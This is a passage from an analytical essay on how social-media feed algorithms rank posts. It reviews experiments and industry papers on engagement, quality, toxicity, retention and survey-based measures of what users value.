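The confound can also make engagement look better for quality than it is. In the 2020 experiments, moving people to a chronological feed increased the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In Twitter's long-running chronological group, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher than in the ranked group. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in both cases also contained terms designed to keep such content away, and that the chronological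 feeds had lost at least some of them. These results therefore don't show that predicting engagement keeps bad content away.

Another weakness of the platforms' trials is that they take ranking away from people who are used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching in both directions, without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. At the start, 76% of the American participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed the 4,965 who finished.

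Among people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed scored 0.14 SD higher on an index of engagement than those who stayed on the chronological one. Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one lowered the index by 0.06 SD, which is not statistically significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being, so people were not measurably more satisfied with their lives on the feed they used more.

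It is hard to say whether the small fall of 0.06 SD contradicts the platforms' own results, because participants reported their own use, which is less accurate than a platform's logs, and about 15% did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who had kept the default.

The political results limit how well a chronological feed can serve as a baseline. Switching to the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by about 0.12 SD, though it did not change which party they supported or how they felt about the two parties. Switching the algorithm off did not move views back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led some people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. A chronological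 feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so if the algorithm introduced someone to some of those accounts, the feed does not show what that person would have read without the algorithm. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of predicted engagement from that of whatever else X had put in its ranking, so it does not show that ranking by engagement caused the political shift.

### Asking people about the posts

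Mosseri concedes that Instagram's ranking over-optimises what the company can measure and undervalues what is harder to measure, according to 24 часа's *Шефът на Инстаграм*, a Bulgarian newspaper report of the same briefing. Asking people about the posts themselves is one way to address this.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, while hiding those tweets from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They then mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the participant wanted to be shown tweets like it. Participants did not know which feed a tweet came from, so they could not base their answers on their opinion of the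 algorithm.

Overall, people wanted the tweets in the algorithmic feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithmic feed would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time if both were political.

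The 52% looks very small beside the effect on use. Twitter's chronological group saw 38% fewer posts a day than everybody else, so everybody else saw about 60% more. The extra use could still come from giving people more of what they wanted, because small improvements in each post can add up to much longer sessions. If the chance that a reader goes on to the next post rises from 90% to 94%, her average session grows from ten posts to nearly 17. The overall result is therefore compatible with a feed that serves people a little better and that they use much more. The political result is harder to explain this way, since the algorithm chose political tweets that people said they wanted less.

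The researchers also asked how each tweet made people feel. The algorithm's choices left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Anger rose most, by 0.27 SD overall and by 0.37 SD for political tweets. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because platforms keep the ranking changes that bring people back. The algorithm's tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08 SD.

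Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that ranks by what people say they want. They scored each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and its readers felt happier and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less partisan and hostile.

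Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted seems to have made their feeds more pleasant partly by making them more one-sided. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People felt no differently about either side than they did after Twitter's own ranking.

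People expressed this preference for their own political side in considered answers, which matters for the argument about impulse. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and others, which found that engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group and that ranking by stated preference reduced it. For politics, Milli and colleagues found the opposite. People may endorse favouring their own political side on reflection, in which case ranking by their reflective preferences instead of their impulses will not correct it.

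A small change to the simulated feed greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. When several tweets had the same score, which was common because there were only three possible scores, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. They had only about 20 tweets per person to work with, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read. But it would have to predict most of the answers, which Milli and colleagues already had.

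The audit has other limits. It captured single moments in people's use of Twitter, and participants had to judge every tweet, though they would normally scroll past many. They were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the tweets' emotions and politics and got similar results, but a language model cannot check what people wanted to see.

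In a more recent study of the same platform, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition or respect for rules, each post in participants' feeds expressed, and compared these with the values participants said they held. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

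Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). But when the algorithm selected from those posts, it tended to promote the values people cared about less (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the algorithm's selections slightly matched Republicans' values.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Participants liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. Replies made up under 7% of recorded actions, but X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like in 2023, and ten times in the weights it published in 2026. An angry reply could therefore bring the user more of what provoked it, which could prompt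 more angry replies. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people.

The correlation with promoted values is also fairly weak, and such a mismatch does not always mean a person dislikes her feed. Someone who values caring most may still want to read about crime in her city. Milli and colleagues asked a question closer to what people want from a feed, and on that question the algorithm did slightly better than chronological order, except in politics.

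### Engagement and quality

Platforms' staff have often found that the most engaging posts are among the worst. Many participants in a workshop organised by Cunningham and colleagues reported this, and considered it a large and important problem, though not one that arises everywhere. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by the company's scoring system. Another, in 2020, examined posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%. Users were less likely to rate these posts "good for the world" than the average post, and more likely to rate them "bad for the world".

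People who want an audience can exploit this. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of trust-and-safety professionals, later examined the posts and links that Facebook listed as most viewed in 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% of them failed a basic check, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was unoriginal.

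The problem seems to be worse for politics and health. BuzzFeed reported that half of the highest-engagement Facebook posts about the 2016 American election were misinformation, far above the average rate. In several leaked analyses, Facebook found that highly engaging posts on civic and health topics were of low quality. In response, Facebook stopped promoting civic posts based on predicted comments and shares in 2021. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they treat civic and health content differently.

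Workshop participants reported the same pattern for sharing, above all for posts that pass through long chains of reshares. Academic studies of sharing have found something similar. A 2021 meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel found that each additional moral-emotional word makes a tweet 12% more likely to be shared, so three such words would raise the chance by about 40%. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. They stress that this is a correlation, and that they could not tell who was sharing the posts. Milli and colleagues point out that studies like these also don't account for whom people follow, and people may have chosen to follow accounts that post angry things.

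Ranking can also make engagement and quality look negatively related when they are not. Suppose the two are unrelated among all available posts, and a platform shows only posts whose scores for the two add up to more than 10. A post with a quality of 2 needs an engagement above 8 to be shown, while a post with a quality of 9 needs an engagement just above 1. Among the posts people see, lower-quality posts will have higher engagement on average, because the platform has removed the posts that scored low on both. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this effect, but the workshop's participants, who had seen data that outsiders have not, thought there was often enough evidence to infer that the negative relationship is real.

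Even if the relationship is real, it concerns quality as raters and classifiers judge it, which differs from what users want. A person can enjoy a copied joke from an anonymous page and lose nothing by it, but a reader who wants a post containing vaccine misinformation probably wouldn't want it if she knew it was false. To learn whether people are better off without engaging low-quality posts, researchers have to remove some and measure the effect.

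### Removing toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, did this with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension, which began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them. A machine-learning model estimated what fraction of human readers would call each post or comment toxic, and the extension hid anything above 30%. Over six weeks, it hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared, and the average toxicity of what this group saw was 73% lower than in the comparison group.

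People used the platforms less, with an index of engagement across all three falling by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was strongest on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day in the browser (9.2%). They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Their posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. These figures come from the January 2025 draft, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026.

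The fall in use on chronological feeds doesn't prove that people lost something valuable. If it did, this experiment would also prove that toxic comments were good for the people who read them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but, when she sees one, cannot resist opening the comments and perhaps replying. For her, toxic posts are moreish in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense.

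Ranking is only part of the reason people see such posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) analyses a large experiment that removed personalised ranking for users of a TikTok-like platform in India. These users shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they looked at fewer posts overall, and to a lesser extent because they became less likely to share toxic ones. The evidence also suggested that people seek out the kinds of content they like. Some of the demand for toxic posts would therefore remain if the ranking changed.

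Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether they want to avoid such posts. They showed some participants more toxic posts than others, recorded who clicked to read the comments, and asked how much each would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. A higher price suggests that the person finds such posts unpleasant to read. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they were not paid to do so.

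The price people asked to read a toxic post depended on the kind of toxicity. They seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, though the evidence was only suggestive, and they found the hateful posts less entertaining. Swearing without hatred did not change the price, and people found posts with it more entertaining than the clean versions. Engagement rose with both kinds of toxicity, so a platform could not tell from the number of clicks which kind to remove.

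## Which kinds of behaviour say most about value?

Some actions a platform records are much better evidence of value than a click. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to compare them. The strength of the evidence depends on how often people take an action on items they value, relative to how often they take it on items they don't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user values half of the 1,000 posts she sees. She clicks on 40% of the posts she values and 30% of the rest, which makes 200 clicks on posts she values and 150 on others. A post she clicked on therefore has a 57% chance (200 out of 350) of being one she values. She presses "like" on 20% of the posts she values and 2% of the rest, so 100 of her 110 likes go to posts she values, and a like raises the probability to 91%. In general:

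odds after the action = odds before × (rate on valued items ÷ rate on other items)

The ratio is 1.33 for the click and 10 for the like.

A missing like is much weaker evidence than a like. It lowers the probability that she values a post only from 50% to 45%, because she doesn't like four-fifths of the posts she values. A platform that relied on likes alone would learn very little about most posts. The probabilities also depend on how many posts she values overall. If she valued only one in ten, a like would raise the probability to 53%, and a click would raise it to 13%. An engineer can't always multiply the ratios for several actions, either. If she has to click on a post before she can like it, the like already implies the click, and multiplying the two ratios would count the click twice.

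An engineer who knew all these rates could work out how likely it is that a user valued each past post, and train the feed to predict that instead of clicks. But nobody knows the rates, because the platform never observes whether a user valued a post.

### Starting from an anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed a way to infer value from users' behaviour and tried it on Twitter's data. The method draws on measurement theory, which social scientists use for things they cannot observe directly, such as quality of life. It treats value as a hidden variable that is either present or absent for each item. The researchers pick one action, the anchor, whose link to value they are willing to assume, and use it to estimate what the other actions imply about value.

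Their data came from Twitter notifications, such as "Users A, B and C just liked User Z's tweet". People could press "See less often" on these, and the researchers used that button as their anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified calculation with the earlier numbers shows how much one such assumption helps in estimating value from clicks. Suppose people value half of their notifications and click on 35% overall. They had clicked on 30% of the notifications on which they pressed "See less often", and by assumption they valued none of these. If the rejected notifications are typical of the ones people don't value, people click on 30% of all the notifications they don't value. They must then click on 40% of the ones they do value for the overall rate to be 35%. These are the rates from the first example, so a click again implies a 57% chance of value.

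The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the notifications people reject are typical of those they don't value. People often open something to see what it is before they reject it. Suppose they are twice as likely to press "See less often" on an unwanted notification if they have clicked on it first. Then they will have clicked on about 46% of the notifications they reject. The calculation would then give a click rate of 46% for notifications people don't value and only 24% for those they do, and a click would appear to lower the chance of value to 34%. If people had clicked on more than 70% of the notifications they rejected, the calculation would give a negative click rate for the ones they value, which is impossible.

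Milli, Belli and Hardt deal with this by drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which actions depend on which others. An arrow from "click" to "See less often" tells the calculation that clicking makes the button press more likely, whatever the user thinks of the item. The anchor also has to meet three conditions:

- Value must change the chance that a user presses the button, whatever else she has done.
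- Pressing it must not lead to any of the other actions, which is plausible if it is usually the last thing she does.
- Once she has pressed it, her earlier clicks must say nothing more about whether she valued the item.

The method also needs a rough estimate of how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. The researchers got this by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had selected. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the ones the algorithm chose. They warn that this heuristic needs care. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, people might click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value, and the method would still count the extra clicks as signs of value.

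They fitted three versions of the network to three days of notifications. The simplest version treated all actions as independent once value is known, and most of its probabilities were below zero. The table gives results from the other two, which start from a 50% chance that the user values a notification.

| Action | Probability of value, ignoring that people click or open before rejecting | Probability of value in the full model |
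|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Liked | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

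With two extra arrows in the model, a 20-second stay went from being evidence against value to being almost conclusive evidence for it. The full model also captured combinations of behaviours that an engineer would struggle to set by hand. The probability of value was 0.91 if someone opened a notification from the home screen and then spent a long time in the app, but only 0.64 if they clicked on it inside the app and then stayed a long time. Presumably the notification had less to do with the long stay when the person was already in the app.

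The researchers chose this model because the order of its results looked sensible, after rejecting two networks whose results looked wrong. This is a fair way to catch mistakes, and they are open about it, but it means the table isn't independent proof that a like is stronger evidence of value than a click. They suggest checking the estimates against survey answers and watching whether more people complain or leave, but they did neither here.

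Their anchor can also fail in ways that changing the model's arrows won't fix. "See less often" is about frequency, so someone may press it on a notification she was glad to get because she gets too many. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people use controls much more than others, so the button may mostly reflect the tastes of a minority. A more serious problem is that some people never press it. Someone who can't stop watching prank clips has no complaint in the moment, and the model will infer from her 20 seconds of viewing that she almost certainly values them. Angry replies raise the same problem. Epstein and colleagues suspected that people on X often reply in order to argue, and someone who wants to argue has no reason to press the button.

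Using a positive action such as the like as the anchor would not be safer. Milli, Belli and Hardt considered the like and decided against it, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely. The action a designer picks defines "value", so the choice is partly moral, even though every step after it is statistical.

YouTube has since added a more elaborate hidden-value model to Shorts, its feed of short videos. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that raw watch time favours long videos, while the share watched favours short ones. Someone who watches 14 seconds of a 15-second clip and 30 seconds of a one-minute clip has spent longer on the second but finished more of the first. The model first predicts each action from the video's length, the user's general habits and the circumstances of the session, without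 considering how well the video suits her. It then counts only what this baseline doesn't explain towards the hidden value.

That value has three parts: how much the viewer consumed, how likely she was to react, and whether her reaction was positive or negative. The ranking score uses the first and third but drops the second, because a tendency to react does not indicate preference unless one knows whether the reaction is positive or negative. In live tests, the new model raised what Chang and colleagues call a primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67%, while the measures YouTube monitors for unwanted side effects did not move. They specify that "value" means whatever underlies the behaviour in a single viewing, not the user's long-term good.

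### Long, effortful and deliberate actions

Platform staff, who usually ask which actions predict that a user will keep coming back, have reached a similar ordering. Participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise broadly agreed that the time someone spends on an item is more informative than whether she saw it. They also considered actions more informative when they take more effort, such as writing a long comment instead of a short one or adding text to a repost, and when they show intent, such as bookmarking an item, following its author or signing up for an event. The workshop's public evidence for this is thin, and rests on YouTube's report that its 2012 switch from clicks towards watch time reduced clicks at first but later raised retention.

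Pinterest, where people browse images called pins and save them to collections, has published a more detailed analysis. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regulars, using it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked at what the new regulars had done on the day before the change.

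Wang and colleagues found that clicking on pins and dipping into many kinds of content were both negative signs when they counted actions per pin shown and compared the result with the same user's recent habits. Both had looked positive before these adjustments, but someone who sees more pins will also click on more of them. Saving pins, following a trail from one pin to related ones, and engaging deeply with varied content all stayed positive. Opening a pin and abandoning it within a second was a useful negative signal. It was about as common as saving, and people were more likely to leave the app afterwards.

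These correlations are fairly modest. Given one person who became a regular and one who did not, the model would score the first higher 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlations also don't establish cause. Someone planning a wedding may save a hundred pins of table decorations and return every day for a month, both because of the wedding. Wang and colleagues used the analysis only to choose which signals to test in live experiments, and they report that feeds trained on those signals raised engagement and retention.

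The wedding example also shows why a platform can't work out the right weights from its logs alone. Logs are plentiful and give precise estimates, but people who save many items differ from people who don't in ways the platform hasn't recorded. Cunningham and colleagues say the resulting bias is hard to remove credibly.

Experiments avoid the bias, but a platform can try only a small fraction of the possible weights. With ten actions and three candidate weights for each, there are 59,049 possible formulas, and real ranking functions often have hundreds of further terms. Each test also needs a very large number of users, because changing a weight barely affects retention. If half of all users return on a given day and a new weight raises this to 50.1%, the standard sample-size formula gives nearly four million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change in a test that checks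 each user once. Running the test for longer may not help. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, found that for several key metrics at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, extra weeks of data did not make the estimated effect any more precise.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

The evidence so far comes from what one person does with an item. Knowing who else approves of it can also be informative, especially in politics, where people may like a post just because it attacks the other side.

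Suppose 80% of each post's readers lean left and 20% lean right. Post A wins approval from 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, while post B wins approval from 60% of each. Overall approval is 74% for A and 60% for B, so a feed that counts likes puts A first. A feed that multiplies the two groups' approval rates gives A 0.09 and B 0.36, so it puts B first. This is one simple form of what researchers call bridging-based ranking, which ranks posts by diverse engagement, meaning approval from people who usually disagree. A like from a political opponent is stronger evidence of quality than a like from an ally, because an ally might have liked the post out of loyalty, whatever its quality.

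Several platforms at the workshop had built measures of diverse engagement, and their staff generally thought it went with higher quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study of comments from 2020, which found that content that engaged a politically mixed audience was of much higher quality than content that engaged people of one persuasion. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying comments and more language that was friendly, helpful and respectful.

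The best-known use is Community Notes on X, which began as Birdwatch. Users write notes that add context to a tweet, and other users rate them. The system favours notes approved by people on both sides of the raters' main division, which doesn't have to be specified in advance. In 2022 Twitter's own researchers found that people rated such notes as more helpful and that the notes were better at correcting false information.

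Bridging is close to ideal for notes that correct a claim, because a note's accuracy is the same for every reader. The argument is weaker for a feed, because diverse engagement is much better evidence about the item than about whether a particular user wants it. The 2023 audit of Twitter found that people preferred more posts from their own political side when asked, so a feed that favours bridging posts may give them less of what they say they want. A post about a rare hobby that 2% of users love would also do badly, for reasons unrelated to politics, unless the system counted only engagement from people who share the hobby. Bridging therefore seems best suited to civic content and comments, where the main worry is harm to other people, and field experiments have begun to test it there.

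### Is coming back better evidence than clicking?

Retention differs from all of these behaviours because it concerns the service as a whole. If the reflective self decides whether to open an app, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. Clickbait, for example, can get a click every time it appears and still lead people to stop using the service.

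A bug in a Bing experiment caused some users to see very poor search results. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the number of distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again because the first attempt failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because these were now more useful compared with the results. Query share and revenue were among the top goals of Bing's executives, so the bug looked like a large improvement when judged by those goals.

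Kohavi and colleagues explain the paradox by splitting the total into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't be the measure of success. Queries per session should fall, provided people still find what they came for. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often, and Bing made this a key part of its measure for judging experiments. Suppose someone has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, and the bug raises this to 2.2 queries per session. Her monthly total goes from 20 to 22. If she later tires of the poor results and comes only eight times a month, the total drops to 17.6, but a short test would record only the earlier rise.

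This is a strong argument against counting queries, and a somewhat weaker one for trusting retention everywhere. People go to a search engine with a task, can tell whether they have finished it, and can easily try a competitor. A feed has no task to finish, and two lines of research suggest that people often return to their feeds only partly because they are worth the time.

People use apps such as Facebook partly out of habit, because they used them the week before. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their screen time with a phone app. They offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes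 a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that.

Another random group could set daily time limits for themselves, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override on the spot. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the minutes people spend on an app reveal what they want, since they were willing to give up money for help in spending fewer.

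Because using the apps makes people use them more later, 22 minutes understates the long-run effect. Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the study took place early in the pandemic. The surveys also helped them set limits that matched their ideal use, which probably enlarged the effect. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults made the estimate larger.

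A 31% cut would barely show in the usual measures of retention. The average participant would go from about 155 minutes a day to 107 but would still count as one daily active user. Daily active use therefore doesn't directly reward a platform for the extra minutes, although it doesn't detect them either. Over 70% of participants also said they often or always check their phones as soon as they wake up, which seems to count against the assumption that a reflective self decides when to visit. But they predicted their own future use to within about 4%, so they were not badly mistaken about what they would do.

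People who overuse a platform can still get a good deal of value from it. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that self-control problems cost American users roughly $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give them benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion. Paying people to cut down raised an index of their well-being by 0.09 SD, mostly because they could concentrate better, but had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. If these figures are roughly right, someone who returns every day probably gets something from the platform, though less than the time she spends on it would suggest.

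But estimates of benefit usually rest on what one person would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it, and the second line of research criticizes this approach. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram use with college students, using real incentives. By the standard measure, both platforms made the students better off, but both made them worse off once the researchers accounted for the harm that other people's use does to anyone not on the platform. The 2023 working paper reports that "large shares of active users" would prefer each platform not to exist.

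People can use an app every day and still wish it didn't exist. Suppose a student values the time she spends on Instagram at 20, and would lose 50 in missed plans and conversations if she were the only one of her friends not on it. She stays, and judging by her behaviour, the app seems to be worth 30 to her. If she and all her friends left together, she would miss nothing and be 20 better off. Her friends are in the same position, so everybody stays. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on the same research, Bursztyn and colleagues say that people feel compelled to use social media.

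College students are probably more exposed to this pressure than most people, and the experiments covered two platforms, so the finding may not carry over to a news app or a video service that people watch alone. Where it does apply, an ordinary product test won't reveal it, because the test changes one user's feed while her friends remain on the platform, so users in both groups still feel pressure to stay. A better ranking formula wouldn't necessarily remove that pressure, which depends more on who else uses the platform than on what the feed shows.

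Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make a broader complaint about the industry's turn to long-term metrics. Their paper, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, is mainly about chatbots but draws lessons from recommender systems. They argue that when platforms moved on from clicks to "long-term value", they mostly defined that value by measures centred on the platform, such as retention and sustained engagement, and treated these as proxies for satisfaction. In their view, this often fails to address harms such as addiction and weakened relationships, and sometimes makes them worse. They cite other people's work for this and add no new data.

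Pinterest's paper says it aims to optimise "long-term user value", and the quantity it formally maximises is the chance that a user returns and stays active. That may be a good goal for Pinterest, and people who return to plan a kitchen may well be getting what they want. But under this definition, a user who comes back more often cannot be worse off, so the experiment could not have detected users who were.

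Return visits are also better evidence of value for some people than for others. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and for more than 100 minutes for another 13%. A daily visit is decent evidence that someone in the first group wants to be there, but much weaker evidence for someone in the second. A platform that offers time limits can begin to tell the two groups apart, because it can see who has set a limit and who keeps reaching it.

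## What can be measured besides behaviour, and how well?

Someone who sets a time limit gives the platform information that is missing from her viewing history. Platforms can collect such statements more widely by asking people about single items or their whole experience, and by offering controls over the feed. They can also pay raters, or train software, to score items without asking the viewer.

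### One answer in 10,000 views

An item-level survey usually appears in the feed, beside or after the item it asks about. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A line at the bottom of the video asks "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Because the question interrupts people, it appears on only about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of viewers who see it respond. The company therefore gets at most about one answer for every 10,000 views.

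Surveys produce far too few answers to order anybody's feed directly, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a fairly simple version. Every day, Meta asks users in a random sample of viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and train a small extra model on them. Its inputs include the predictions the ranking system already makes about the user's behaviour.

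So the platform largely uses the survey to learn how to reweight behaviour it was already predicting. This is valuable, because nobody can tell from clicks alone how often people click on things they don't value. But if the model's inputs are all the same for a hooked viewer and a happy one, it will predict the same survey answer for both.

Meta compared the new model with its older rule for guessing people's interests. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the old rule's predicted matches and 63.2% of the new model's. The new model also identified 66.1% of the real matches, up from 45.4%, and its overall accuracy was 71.5%, up from 59.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests, so guessing "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The improvement is large, but it starts from a very low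 base, and more than a third of the new model's predicted matches are still wrong.

One platform at the workshop reported that its survey models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, though some do better. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Even a weak prediction helps, because a feed chooses from so many candidates. If predictions and answers both followed bell curves, the 1% of candidates with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.53 standard deviations above average, and a user would rate one of them above a random candidate about 65% of the time. A perfect model would raise the average by 2.67 standard deviations, so the weak one achieves a fifth of the possible gain.

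Even a correlation of 0.2 may overstate how useful the model is for ranking a feed. Some people give high marks to everything. A model that has learned to identify them will predict their answers well, even if it can't predict which of two videos any of them would prefer. To check for this, engineers need several answers from the same person, which they rarely have. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) had this problem at TikTok, so in *USM* they tested their survey model against each user's likes, shares, dislikes and reports instead. This was practical, but it relied on the same kind of behavioural data that the survey was supposed to correct.

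### Getting a few answers to count

If engineers simply add the survey answers to the rest of the training data, the answers have little effect because they are vastly outnumbered by the billions of clicks and viewing times. Li and colleagues instead use the answers to update only a small, separate set of parameters. The main model can use what these parameters have learned but can't overwrite it. In a further training step, adapted from a method for aligning chatbots with human preferences, Li and colleagues push the main model towards the videos that the survey parameters score highly. The main model still produces the final order.

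In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, also at Kuaishou. Behavioural signals about a video often conflict. A video may be likely to get a long viewing time but no like, or the reverse. Their model gives each video a score and an uncertainty, and learns to raise the uncertainty when the signals would rank the video very differently. Pairs of videos with high uncertainty then count for more in training.

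Across 3 million samples, the uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the ranking implied by averaged behaviour and the one implied by questionnaire answers. Behaviour was most misleading about satisfaction where the behavioural signals contradicted one another, so a platform could use the uncertainty to decide where to ask its few survey questions. In their live tests, however, Shao and colleagues judged "user satisfaction" by retention, time in the app, likes, comments and similar behaviour, all of which rose slightly. They used the questionnaires only in the offline evaluation.

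Three of these systems have published results from live use.

| System | What the survey asks | Change in answers and complaints | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels (Meta) | Whether the video matches the user's interests | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84% | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| Kuaishou, two parts of the app (Li and colleagues) | Whether the user is satisfied with the video | "Satisfied" up 0.9% and 0.5%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7% and 1.1% | Time in the app up 0.40% and 0.34% |
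| TikTok (Yu and colleagues) | Whether the user likes the video, and whether it is suitable for TikTok | "Inappropriate" answers down 2.06%, reports down 1.75%, dislikes down 2.57% | Long-term retention up 0.01% from one improvement to the model |

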